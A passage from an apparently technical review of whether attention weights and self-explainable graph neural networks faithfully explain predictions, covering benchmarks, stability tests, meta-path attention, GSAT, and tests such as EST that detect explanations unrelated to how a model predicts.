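Ranking edges by their distance from the target can score even higher. Suppose the target is the top of a house, and one of the house's middle nodes has an edge to an outside node with 20 other neighbours. The three-layer computation tree then includes the six house edges and 21 others. Ranking these edges by how close their nearer end is to the target, and counting ties as half, gives an AUROC of 0.90. This is close to GNNExplainer's 0.89 on the GAT, and it requires no trained network.

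GAtt also benefits from closeness. Shin and colleagues noticed that it concentrated on the edges closest to the target even within a house, and linked this to the pitfall Faber and colleagues had described. GAtt's 0.96 on BA-Shapes is therefore less impressive than it looks. Its 0.998 on Infection is harder to explain by closeness, because a target's other edges are as close as the one on the path. For example, when a target is one step from an infected node, only one of its own edges is correct.

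### Other routes to the right label

A faithful explanation can also get a low score. With the number of neighbours as a feature, a GAT on BA-Shapes can usually recognise the top of a house from that node and its two direct neighbours, but the planted answer includes all six house edges. If the network used only the two edges into the target, a faithful explanation might rank those first and the rest in random order. Its expected AUROC would be (2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/6, or 0.67, which is lower than the 0.80 for averaged attention.

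Fontanesi and colleagues showed that networks do use such alternatives. They trained three kinds of GNN, none with attention, on four graph classification datasets, and all of them reached perfect accuracy. But in three of the datasets, the average number of neighbours per node alone separates the classes. In BA-2motifs, for example, a house has one more edge than a five-node ring, which raises the average from 2 to 2.08.

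They then scored explanations separately against the planted pattern and against the nodes with more than three neighbours, which raise the average. The table shows the results on BA2grid, where the network has to detect a 3×3 grid. The explanations come from class activation mapping, which scores each node by its contribution to the final output.

| Network | AUROC for the planted grid | AUROC for nodes with many neighbours |
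|---|---|---|
| Graph convolution | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Graph echo state network | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The echo state network, whose message-passing weights keep their random starting values, seems to have counted neighbours instead of detecting the grid. Its explanations would look worse than those of the graph convolution network if judged only by the planted answer, although they may describe their own model just as well.

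Removing the planted edges can show whether a network needs them. *GInX-Eval* (2023) reports that performance fell sharply without them, but removing random edges lowered it about as much on every dataset except the one involving benzene rings. One reason is that random selections include some planted edges. On those other datasets, the test can't establish that the planted edges matter more to the network than other edges do.

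This criticism applies less to Infection because the information can often reach the target only along the planted path. He and colleagues used a four-layer GNN without attention and searched for the strongest chain of edge contributions leading to the target. In their example, the search recovered the planted path from an infected node three steps away.

Newer benchmarks try to avoid these pitfalls. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a generator of synthetic graphs designed to avoid redundant and trivial answers. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues instead changed what the network learned. They labelled molecules by whether they contained one chemical group, but increased how often a second group appeared with it in the training data. The networks gradually came to detect the combination, so a faithful explanation should highlight both groups.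 Class activation mapping and Integrated Gradients followed this change most consistently. This method comes closer to testing faithfulness than a fixed planted answer does, because the correct explanation changes with the network.

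## Whether the weights survive perturbation, retraining and comparison with other measures

Real graphs seldom come with a known correct explanation, so researchers look for other signs that attention weights are reliable. One is stability, meaning that an explanation changes little after an irrelevant change to the graph. Another is agreement with other measures of importance, such as gradients. Neither guarantees faithfulness, and several of the studies below found weights that did well on one measure and badly on another.

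### Stability and faithfulness

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, define the two properties separately. Both definitions use small changes to a target node's features or edges. Let $E_u$ be the explanation for target $u$, $u'$ a changed version of $u$, and $\mathcal{K}$ a set that contains $u$ and its changed versions. Then

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \left\| f(\mathcal{G}_{u'}) - f\big(t(E_u, \mathcal{G}_{u'})\big) \right\|_2, \qquad \text{instability} = \mathcal{D}(E_u, E_{u'})$$

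Here $f$ is the model's prediction, $t$ removes everything the explanation leaves out, and $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance between explanations. Unfaithfulness compares the explanation with the model, whereas instability compares two explanations and counts only changes to the graph that leave the prediction the same.

An explanation can therefore be perfectly stable and give no information about the model. *GRAFT* (2026) compares its method for finding the features a GNN relies on across a whole dataset with a baseline that selects features by how often they occur. The baseline selects the same features after every retraining because its selection doesn't depend on the network. Yuan and colleagues attached two irrelevant nodes near each target and found that the most stable method was also significantly less accurate at finding the planted answer.

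A faithful explanation can also be unstable, because it has to change when the network reaches its prediction in a different way. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021) requires an explanation to follow the mechanism behind the prediction and ignore everything else. Some instability also comes from the network itself. Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper limit on the instability of gradient explanations, and the limit rises with the size of the GNN's learned weights.

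### What a new neighbour does to the weights

When a node gains a neighbour, its attention weights always change, because the new neighbour takes a share of a fixed total. In a GAT's first layer, the existing neighbours are still ranked in the same order by weight, since their scores depend only on features that haven't changed. In later layers the ranking can change too, because the new neighbour alters the representations used to compute the scores.

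Suppose A in the worked example gains a neighbour D with features (ln 16, 0). D takes 16/20 of the attention, B's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/10, C's drops from 1/4 to 1/20, and the output drops from 1 to 0.2. The weights change a great deal, but they correctly show that the layer now takes most of its information from D.

In *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) attacked graph neural networks by adding 20 nodes and 20 random edges to a graph and optimising the new nodes' features to disrupt the network as much as possible. On Amazon-Photo, a graph of 7,650 products, the attack lowered a GAT's F1 score from 0.82 to 0.24 and shifted its attention weights. Hu and colleagues conclude that this instability undermines attention as a faithful explanation.

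The conclusion doesn't follow from that result. By Agarwal and colleagues' definition, an explanation should stay the same only if the prediction does. Most predictions changed here, so unchanged weights would have been more suspicious.

The drop is also surprisingly large for 20 edges. If the GAT for this dataset has one layer, as Hu and colleagues describe, each new edge could affect only the node at its end. Even in a two-layer network, 20 edges would reach about 640 products on average. The attack may have added 20 edges per new node, or the scores may cover only part of the graph.

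### Training the weights to be stable

Hu and colleagues propose a replacement for ordinary attention, called FGAI (Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation). It has to meet four conditions:

- Its $k$ largest weights belong mostly to the same edges as the original GAT's.
- Those top $k$ edges stay mostly the same when someone perturbs the weights.
- Its predictions are close to the original GAT's.
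- Its predictions change little when someone perturbs the weights.

The third condition is necessary because weights that rank neighbours identically can produce different outputs. Weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.051, 0.049) give three neighbours the same ranking, but the second set places 90% of the weight on the first neighbour and very little on the other two.

Training starts from a GAT with attention weights $w$ and looks for new weights $\tilde{w}$ that minimise

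$$D\big(y(\tilde{w}), y(w)\big) + \lambda_1 L_{k_1}(w, \tilde{w}) + \lambda_2 \max_{\|\delta\| \le R} D\big(y(\tilde{w}), y(\tilde{w}+\delta)\big) + \lambda_3 \max_{\|\rho\| \le R} L_{k_2}(\tilde{w}, \tilde{w}+\rho)$$

Here $y$ is the output, $D$ measures the distance between two outputs, and the $\lambda$s set the strength of each term. In each round, an inner optimisation searches for the most damaging perturbations $\delta$ and $\rho$, and an outer one adjusts $\tilde{w}$ to reduce their effect. Hu and colleagues perturb the weights instead of the graph, reasoning that any change to the graph eventually affects the weights.

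Gradient descent can't use the overlap between two top-$k$ lists directly, because the overlap changes in jumps. The loss $L_k$ stands in for it. It takes the edges in either list and adds up the absolute differences between their weights:

$$L_k(w, \tilde{w}) = \frac{1}{2k}\left(\|w_S - \tilde{w}_S\|_1 + \|w_{\tilde{S}} - \tilde{w}_{\tilde{S}}\|_1\right)$$

where $S$ and $\tilde{S}$ are the top-$k$ edges under $w$ and $\tilde{w}$.

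This substitute fails in the last term of the objective. Hu and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute values in $\rho$ to $R$. The difference between $\tilde{w}$ and $\tilde{w}+\rho$ is just $\rho$, so the worst case is $R/k$ whatever the weights are. As written, the term meant to stabilise the explanation therefore has no effect on training.

The table gives results for the GAT. Layer normalisation and adversarial training are general defences against attacks. The attention shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the weights before and after the attack. It measures how much the two distributions differ, and its values are tiny because Hu and colleagues divide by the number of edges.

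| Dataset | Model | F1 before attack | F1 after attack | Attention shift (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Photo | Ordinary GAT | 0.82 | 0.24 | 6.67 |
| Amazon-Photo | Layer normalisation | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.45 |
| Amazon-Photo | Adversarial training | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.46 |
| Amazon-Photo | FGAI | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Arxiv | Ordinary GAT | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Arxiv | Layer normalisation | 0.07 | 0.07 | 4.57 |
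| Arxiv | Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Arxiv | FGAI | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

FGAI clearly protects predictions, but adversarial training comes close and does better for GATv2 on Amazon-Photo (0.88 after the attack, compared with 0.83 for FGAI). The evidence that FGAI protects attention weights is less clear. On Arxiv, the ordinary GAT's weights shifted about as much as FGAI's, yet the ordinary GAT lost nearly all its accuracy and FGAI lost none. The size of the shift is therefore a poor guide to the damage to predictions. With layer normalisation on Amazon-Photo, both the weights and the predictions were stable, but most of the predictions were wrong.

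Hu and colleagues also removed terms from the objective one at a time. For the GAT on Amazon-Photo, removing the term for stable predictions lowered the F1 score by more than 0.04. Removing either of the two top-$k$ terms changed the score by at most 0.005, and the attention shift stayed between 1.37 and 1.40 in every version. So the gain in stability on this dataset didn't depend on the terms designed to produce it. The top-$k$ condition is loose, since $k$ is about half the length of the attention vector for the whole graph, and the condition can hold even if a node's top-ranked neighbour changes.

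### Deleting edges after an attack

A deletion test by the same researchers is closer to a test of faithfulness. They ranked all the edges by attention, deleted up to half of them from the top or the bottom, and counted how many of the originally correct predictions stayed correct. On the clean Amazon-Photo graph, that share fell by about 13 percentage points for the ordinary GAT with each 10% of edges deleted from the top, and by about 4 points with each 10% deleted from the bottom.

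After the attack, deleting the 10% of edges with the largest weights lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and deleting the 10% with the smallest weights raised it by about 11. Edges with small weights were causing much of the lost accuracy, so the weights no longer showed which edges the predictions depended on. With FGAI, the attacked graph gave nearly the same pattern as the clean one. Deleting the edges with the largest weights lowered accuracy by 12 points, and deleting those with the smallest lowered it by 2.

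Some of the difference on the clean graph may arise because the softmax gives large weights to edges into nodes with few neighbours, and deleting those edges can cut the nodes off. Hu and colleagues compared FGAI with other trained models but not with equal weights, which would have measured this effect.

### Retraining the network

If two training runs produce networks that rely on different evidence, faithful explanations of those networks should differ. Differences in attention weights between runs are therefore a problem mainly for users who treat the weights as facts about the data, such as researchers looking for genes behind a disease.

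Different training runs sometimes seem to rely on different evidence. *GRAFT* compared its lists of important features across random starting values. The overlap (intersection divided by union) was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora but only 0.11 for a GAT on Citeseer. The lists contain words rather than attention weights, and the explanation method may cause some of the variation.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) retrained transformer language models and found that their attention heads were much less stable between runs than the residual stream, the running representation that every layer reads and adds to. Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. Training with decoupled weight decay made the heads considerably more consistent. It's unclear how much of this carries over to GATs, most of which have no middle layers.

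El and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether attention weights in graph models survive retraining. Two heads in one layer start from different random values, so comparing them is a little like comparing two training runs. In models that attend only along the graph's edges, as a GAT does, the weights of two heads were strongly correlated on Cora and Citeseer, and less so on graphs where linked nodes usually have different labels. But near-uniform weights would also be strongly correlated, because both heads would give larger weights in smaller neighbourhoods.

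Post hoc explanations also have stability problems. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) ran explainers three times on the same trained GNN and found that the explanations changed while their quality stayed about the same, which suggests several equally good explanations exist. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) describes attacks that change a GNN's explanations but leave its predictions correct. Altering two edges could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation. Because the predictions stay correct, this is instability in the strict sense, unlike the shift in Hu and colleagues' attack.

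### Attention over meta-paths

Some graphs have several types of node and edge. In DBLP, a database of computer science publications, the nodes are authors, papers and conferences. A meta-path is a sequence of relation types that links two nodes, such as author–paper–author, which joins people who wrote a paper together. Another, author–paper–conference–paper–author, joins people who published at the same conference. Each meta-path turns the graph into a simpler one whose nodes all have the same type.

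HAN, a model introduced in *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (2019), uses attention at two levels. First, it runs a GAT-style layer on each meta-path's graph, which gives node $v$ a representation $h_v^{(m)}$ for each meta-path $m$. Then it combines them:

$$h_v = \sum_m A_m\, h_v^{(m)}$$

The weights $A_m$ sum to one, and people often interpret them as the importance of each kind of relationship. They are much easier to read than edge weights because a model has only one per meta-path.

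*Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests this reading on three datasets with two meta-paths each. The model predicts an author's research area in DBLP, a paper's category from shared authors and subjects in ACM, and a film's genre from shared actors and directors in IMDB. The paper also tests HAN-GCN, which replaces the GAT layers with GCN layers, so the only learned attention is between meta-paths.

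Their measure compares attention with gradients in four steps:

1. For each test node, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the node features in each meta-path's graph, and add up the gradients' lengths.
2. Divide each meta-path's total by the sum over both, and average over the test nodes. The result, $S_m$, is the meta-path's share of the gradient.
3. Train the model 100 times from different random starting values, recording $A_m$ and $S_m$ each time.
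4. Calculate the rank correlation between $A_m$ and $S_m$ across the 100 runs.

The table gives Kendall's τ. A value of 0.70 means that in about 85% of pairs of runs, the run with more attention on a meta-path also had the larger gradient share for that meta-path.

| Model | ACM | DBLP | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.44 | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.70 |
| HAN-GCN | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.86 |

On DBLP, attention correlated with gradients in HAN-GCN but was essentially unrelated to them in HAN. Jiang and colleagues suggest that HAN can make up for a small weight on a meta-path by choosing good neighbours within it. That would fit the results on DBLP and IMDB, but on ACM the correlation is slightly higher for HAN than for HAN-GCN.

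### What agreement with gradients can show

A high correlation across runs doesn't mean that attention picks the right meta-path. Suppose there are two meta-paths, and three runs give the first one attention weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and gradient shares of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The rank correlation is 1, but in every run attention favours the second path and the gradient favours the first. Conversely, the correlation can be near zero even when attention picks the right path every time, for example if all runs give the first path nearly the same large weight and large gradient share. The paper acknowledges that its measure captures "consistency, not necessarily correctness".

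Some correlation is also built in, because the formula for $h_v$ multiplies each meta-path's representation by $A_m$. All else equal, doubling the weight doubles the gradient that passes through that representation. The lack of correlation for HAN on DBLP is therefore more informative than the high values on IMDB. Shin and colleagues' attention-reduction experiment had a similar overlap between the score and the test.

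Gradients aren't necessarily faithful either. Agarwal and colleagues found that gradient-based methods did poorly on faithfulness and stability in experiments on nine datasets. Jiang and colleagues checked their gradient scores by keeping only the top-ranked nodes, and then by removing them. With HAN on ACM, keeping only the top nodes preserved 97.6% of predictions, compared with 89.2% for random nodes. Removing the top nodes changed 32.2% of predictions, compared with 3.8% for random nodes.

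With HAN-GCN on DBLP, however, the top-ranked nodes and random nodes both preserved 93.6% of predictions. Removing the top-ranked nodes changed 7.2% of predictions, and removing random nodes changed 6.4%. Attention correlated fairly well with gradients in this model (0.60), but the gradients ranked nodes hardly better than chance. The gradients might still divide importance correctly between two meta-paths, but the test of individual nodes doesn't measure that.

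### Forcing the attention

Jiang and colleagues also replaced the learned weights with fixed ones, putting all the attention on one meta-path or dividing it equally. On ACM and DBLP, one path alone did almost as well as the learned weights, while the other did much worse.

On IMDB, HAN-GCN's learned attention collapsed towards a single meta-path, but equal weights gave a higher F1 score. The model also had the highest correlation between attention and gradients, at 0.86.

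The two findings are compatible. The network probably did rely mostly on one path, and the attention weights and gradients both reflected that, but it had learned to neglect another path that contained useful information. Someone debugging the network would therefore learn from the weights, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that shared directors (or shared actors) have little to do with a film's genre.

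### Masking objects in laser scans

*Semantic Interpretation and Validation of Graph Attention-based Explanations for GNN Models* (Panagiotaki, De Martini and Kunze, 2023) compared attention with the effect of removing whole types of object. Its model, SEM-GAT, estimates how a vehicle moved between two lidar (laser) scans by matching points in one scan with points in the next. The last layer's attention weights are confidence scores for the candidate matches, and the final calculation uses them to align the scans, so they affect the output more directly than the weights in most GATs.

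Panagiotaki and colleagues averaged the attention weights for each type of object in each of 11 recorded drives. Poles or pavements had the highest average weight in ten drives, and fences had the highest in the motorway drive. The high weights for poles and pavements are plausible, since poles and kerbs are distinctive landmarks. Large buildings ranked lower, which the researchers attribute to the many similar points on the buildings' surfaces.

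Panagiotaki and colleagues then masked types of object and measured how far the distribution of attention shifted and how much the error in the estimated movement changed. When they masked one type at a time, the two changes were strongly correlated across the drives, and they conclude that attention weights are valid indicators of importance.

The table gives the change in error, in hundredths, for five of the drives. The measure adds a rotation in degrees to a distance in metres and does not show whether the error rose or fell.

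| Drive | Type with most attention | Second | Third | Top three together | Three random types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.02 | 1.46 |
| 04 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 2.42 | 0.18 |
| 05 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 2.59 | 0.14 |
| 07 | 2.10 | 2.11 | 2.28 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 2.31 | 0.33 |

The changes differ much more between drives than between types of object within a drive, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between drives. Within drives, attention was a poor guide to which of the top three types mattered most. Masking the type with the most attention had the largest effect in only one of the 11 drives. This may be because the top types often had similar average weights, but Panagiotaki and colleagues didn't mask any low-ranked type on its own for comparison.

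Masking the top three types together had a larger effect than masking three random types in eight of the nine drives where the model could still estimate the movement. That supports the researchers' conclusion, but the number of points masked could also explain it. In drive 07, the random types were bicycles, traffic signs and less common vehicles, which take up little of a scan. In drive 00, they were vegetation, tree trunks and terrain, and masking them had a larger effect than masking the top three.

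### Attention graphs

A graph transformer can let every node attend to every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. El and colleagues used such a model to test whether learned attention recovers the graph. They call their product of attention matrices, described earlier, an attention graph.

One study compared three kinds of learned attention in models with one or two layers. The first works only along edges, as in a GAT. The second covers all pairs of nodes but adds a bonus to the score for nodes that are close in the graph. The third covers all pairs without the bonus. For the last two, the researchers kept the largest weights, about as many as the graph has edges, and used an F1 score to measure how well these matched the real edges.

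The scores ranged from 28% to 86% with the bonus and were below 4% on all seven datasets without it. On Cora, the one-layer, one-head model without the bonus scored 0.13%, about what randomly chosen pairs would score, and gave non-neighbours slightly more attention on average than neighbours. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% for attention along edges. Attention in a GAT therefore follows the graph only because the design restricts it to edges.

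In the models without the bonus, a few nodes received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the network classifies nodes by comparing them with these "reference nodes", but they didn't test this by removing the nodes. The messages from these nodes may instead be too small to matter, as with the separator marker in BERT, or the method may exaggerate the pattern in two-layer models. Multiplying two attention matrices replaces each row with a weighted average of the first layer's rows, so the rows become more alike and all nodes appear to attend to the same few.

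El and colleagues also report that models can be similarly accurate while routing information differently. In two-layer, two-head models, attention with the bonus went largely from each node to itself, while attention without it went to the reference nodes. Their accuracies were close on two small graphs of university web pages, at 75% and 77% on Texas and 78% and 81% on Wisconsin. The gap was larger on two graphs of Wikipedia articles, at 63% and 50% on Chameleon and 44% and 36% on Squirrel.

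This resembles the argument over text models, where different attention weights gave the same predictions. But these models have different designs and were trained separately, so each attention graph could correctly describe its own model. Models with equal accuracy can also make different predictions. Texas has only about 55 test pages, and two models that each get 42 right could disagree on up to 26.

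## Attention trained to serve as the explanation

Training adjusts a GAT's attention weights only to improve its predictions. A self-explainable GNN also trains its edge weights to select the part of the graph that the prediction will use. Research from 2026 shows that such a network can predict perfectly while selecting nodes that have nothing to do with the label, so its weights may not be trustworthy even though it has to predict from what it selects.

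### Selecting before predicting

Most self-explainable GNNs have two parts. An extractor $e$ gives each edge or node of a graph $G$ a score between 0 and 1, and a classifier $g$ predicts the label from the graph that these scores select:

$$f(G) = g(e(G))$$

A GAT uses messages from all of a node's neighbours instead of selecting among them, because softmax gives each neighbour a positive weight. An extractor can reject all of a node's edges by scoring them near 0.

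Methods in this family, such as the early GISST, usually give each edge or node one score for the whole network, and their loss includes a term for the scores. Hu and colleagues' FGAI also adds loss terms for the attention weights, but these are meant to make the weights stable, not to select anything.

Some self-explainable GNNs learn typical subgraphs, or prototypes, for each class instead. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested two such models by masking their prototypes and concluded that the prototypes did not faithfully explain the classes.

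### Graph stochastic attention

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced GSAT (Graph Stochastic Attention), which classifies whole graphs. In training, it works as follows:

1. A GNN encodes the full graph and produces a representation $h_u$ for each node.
2. A small neural network turns the representations at the two ends of an edge into a probability $p_{uv}$.
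3. The model keeps each edge with probability $p_{uv}$, independently of the others. (A smooth approximation of this random choice makes gradient descent possible.)
4. The same GNN encodes the remaining graph from its original features, and a final layer predicts the label.

The loss is the classification error plus a penalty on the probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum_{(u,v)} D(p_{uv}), \qquad D(p) = (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r} + p\log\frac{p}{r}$$

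The number $r$ is the default probability of keeping an edge, usually 0.7. The penalty $D(p)$ limits how much information about the original graph reaches the classifier. For each edge, it is 0 at $p = 0.7$, 0.36 at $p = 1$ and 1.20 at $p = 0$. Because the penalty is higher for deleting an edge for certain than for keeping it for certain, it doesn't favour small explanations the way a limit on size would.

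An edge that is missing from 30% of samples is unreliable evidence. If the prediction needs the edge, training can reduce the error by raising $p$ towards 1, which adds a penalty of up to $0.36\beta$. Other edges can stay at 0.7. The explanation consists of the edges with the highest probabilities.

Miao and colleagues also prove that GSAT's ideal objective, $I(G_S;Y) - \beta I(G_S;G)$, can identify the true cause of a label. Here $I$ is mutual information, $G_S$ is the subgraph selected from the graph $G$, and $Y$ is the label. If a pattern in each graph determines the label through an invertible function, apart from independent noise, that pattern maximises the objective for any $\beta$ from 0 to 1. Invertibility is a strong condition. It fails if either of two chemical groups can make a molecule mutagenic, because the label doesn't reveal which group was present. The theorem also doesn't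 rule out other subgraphs that score equally well.

### What GSAT achieved

The table gives AUROCs for finding the planted answer. The post hoc methods explain GIN models, and GSAT uses GIN as its GNN. In Spurious-Motif, the label depends on an attached pattern, but in 90% of the training graphs the background also matches the label.

| Method | BA-2motifs | MUTAG | MNIST-75sp (digits) | Spurious-Motif |
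|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.674 | 0.620 | 0.590 | 0.589 |
| PGExplainer | 0.846 | 0.609 | 0.693 | 0.723 |
| GraphMask | 0.925 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.667 |
| GSAT, trained from scratch | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.720 |
| GSAT, starting from a trained GIN | 0.974 | 0.978 | 0.837 | 0.836 |

GSAT's scores also varied less between training runs on the first three datasets. Its accuracy stayed within a percentage point of GIN's on digits, film reviews and a dataset of molecules tested against HIV. On Spurious-Motif, GSAT trained from scratch raised accuracy from 38.6% to 44.2%. But when Miao and colleagues used PNA, a stronger GNN, on that dataset, GSAT lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 57.0%.

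Miao and colleagues call the weights of ordinary graph attention "low-fidelity" and say that several weights per edge are hard to combine into one explanation. On a version of Spurious-Motif with a weaker misleading background, GSAT's AUROC was 0.80. It fell to 0.66 without the penalty, 0.60 without the random sampling and 0.63 without either. They infer that GAT attention, which isn't random, may not explain predictions well. This evidence is indirect, because they didn't test a GAT and the altered models, unlike a GAT, still gave each edge one score between 0 and 1, with no softmax. With PNA, removing the randomness lowered the AUROC only from 0.83 to 0.80.

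*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. It lists a baseline called "GAT" that scored 0.917 on a dataset of mutagenic molecules, where GSAT scored 0.990. This baseline is an extractor with sigmoid scores, trained on the classification error alone, so the comparison shows what the penalty adds but gives no information about softmax attention weights.

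### An explanation that only encodes the label

High AUROCs mean that GSAT often highlights the right edges, but its predictions may not depend on them. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) reports limitations in both the models and the measures of faithfulness. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more basic failure, in which the explanation is unrelated to how the model predicts the label.

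Their main example is an artificial dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red ones, and 0 otherwise. The green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so their presence carries no information about the label. Yet the following model is always right:

- The extractor compares the numbers of red and blue nodes. It selects the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
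- The classifier predicts 1 if it receives the violet node and 0 if it receives the green one.

For a graph with three red and two blue nodes, the explanation is the green node. A user would conclude that green nodes indicate class 0, although the model reached its answer by counting red and blue nodes.

GSAT's loss is even lower for this uninformative explanation than for an informative one. Azzolin and colleagues score nodes instead of edges and use $r = 0.3$ for this dataset, so each selected node adds $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$ to the loss and each node left at 0.3 adds nothing. Selecting the green node adds 1.20. Selecting the three red nodes adds 3.61, though they would guarantee the label because there are only two blue nodes. Both selections allow a perfect prediction, so only this penalty separates them.

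Azzolin and colleagues prove that GSAT and four other self-explainable GNNs can reach the lowest possible loss in this way. The proof assumes that the correct label is a fixed function of the graph, that every graph contains one such uninformative node per class, and that the extractor fully selects or rejects each node and selects at least one. A second theorem shows that selecting uninformative subgraphs no larger than the true explanation gives a loss at least as low as selecting the true explanation.

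This doesn't contradict Miao and colleagues' theorem, because the uninformative node can have the same objective value as the true pattern. Without noise, each selection reveals the label and nothing else, so $I(G_S;Y)$ and $I(G_S;G)$ both equal the label's entropy $H(Y)$, and the objective is $(1-\beta)H(Y)$ for either selection.

### How the label gets into the selection

The extractor can encode the label in its selection because it computes scores after message passing, when each node's representation already contains information about other nodes.

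Suppose every graph contains three nodes in a line, K–J–L. K and L have different features that never change, while J has a feature $x$ that is 0 or 1 and equals the label. After one layer, the representations of K and L both contain $x$. The extractor can therefore select K when $x = 1$ and L when $x = 0$, and the classifier can predict the label from which of the two was selected. J never appears in the explanation, although only its feature predicts the label.

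In GSAT, the information leaks only through the scores, because the classifier re-encodes the selected graph from the original features. If a model instead passed K's representation to the classifier, that representation would already contain $x$, so the prediction could depend on J's feature even if the extractor selected K in every graph.

Ordinary message passing is enough for the K–J–L example but not for RBGV, where no edge reaches the green and violet nodes. Azzolin and colleagues used a GNN that adds a sum over all nodes to every layer, so even an isolated node's representation depends on the numbers of red and blue nodes. The kind of GNN therefore affects which parts of the graph can influence a score.

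Computing scores from the original features would prevent the trick in the K–J–L example. K's score would then be the same in every graph, and an edge score that changed with $x$ would have to belong to one of J's own edges. GISST computes its edge probabilities this way. But such scores can't take an edge's surroundings into account, so two bonds between the same types of atom get the same score even if only one is part of a toxic group.

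An ordinary GAT is less likely to encode the label in its attention weights, because every neighbour's message gets through anyway. It can still do so to some extent, as shown by the combinatorial shortcuts that Bai and colleagues found in text models.

### Planting an explanation

Azzolin and colleagues tested whether real networks can learn such behaviour. For each class, they chose irrelevant nodes to serve as the explanation, then trained the extractor to score those nodes 1 and all others 0 while training the whole model to predict the label. The table gives the results for GSAT. F1 measures how closely the model's explanations matched the chosen ones on correctly classified graphs.

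| Dataset | Planted explanation | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, with planted explanation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | Green or violet node | 100.0% | 99.1% | 0.997 |
| Digits | Background pixels | 94.7% | 93.8% | 0.936 |
| Mutagenic molecules | Hydrogen or carbon atoms | 80.6% | 79.6% | 0.950 |
| Sentences | Comma or full stop | 84.0% | 82.6% | 0.972 |

The attack reduced accuracy only slightly. It requires control over training, which a company that sells predictions would have, and such a company might want to hide its use of a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues turned off the usual penalties on the scores, so the experiment shows what these models can learn, not what GSAT's own loss leads to.

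They also planted an explanation that people would find convincing. They coloured two corners of each digit image with a colour that revealed the class, then trained GSAT to highlight only the digit. Its accuracy was 99.9%, and its explanations matched the digit almost perfectly (F1 of 0.991). But swapping the colours for those of another class lowered accuracy to 3.4%, which showed that the model relied heavily on the corners its explanations left out. Scoring these explanations against human-provided answers would have rated them nearly perfect.

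### Tests that miss the failure

Faithfulness measures can miss it too. The table shows four tests on the graph with three red and two blue nodes, for which the model predicts 0 and gives the green node as its explanation.

| Test | Change to the graph | New prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | Keep only the green node | 0, because red and blue tie at zero | Accepted |
| Random edge deletion | Delete edges between red and blue nodes | 0, because the counts stay the same | Accepted |
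| Fidelity+ | Remove the green node | Undecided | Accepted |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | Keep the green node, remove two red ones | 1, because blue now outnumbers red | Rejected |

Tests of necessity such as Fidelity+ are unsuitable here because the classifier depends on the green node, which it uses as a code for a decision the extractor has already made.

Azzolin and colleagues propose the last test in the table, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It looks for the largest change in the prediction over all graphs $G'$ that contain the explanation $R$ and lie within the original graph $G$:

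$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two predictions. Checking every $G'$ would take too long, so they sample 50 of them, keeping each node outside the explanation with probability 1/2 and then doing the same for the edges. They take the maximum because an average could hide a rare but decisive change.

The next table shows the percentage of GSAT's planted explanations that each test rejected. Ideally, every figure would be 100. "Swapping" replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph from the same class.

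| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Random edge deletion | Swapping | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| Digits | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Mutagenic molecules | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| Sentences | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |

Swapping's high scores overstate how well it works, because it also rejects many explanations that contain all the relevant nodes. In a control experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT to give such explanations. Swapping rejected 78% of them on RBGV and 35% on the digits, while EST rejected 1% and 5%.

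EST still missed half of the planted explanations on RBGV. Random deletion tends to remove the same share of each colour, so a graph with 40 red and 10 blue nodes becomes one with about 20 and 5, and the prediction stays the same. Taking more samples raised the share it rejected to about 65%. EST can also reject a faithful explanation if the model behaves oddly on incomplete graphs. It can't detect irrelevant extra nodes, so an explanation that includes the whole graph always passes.

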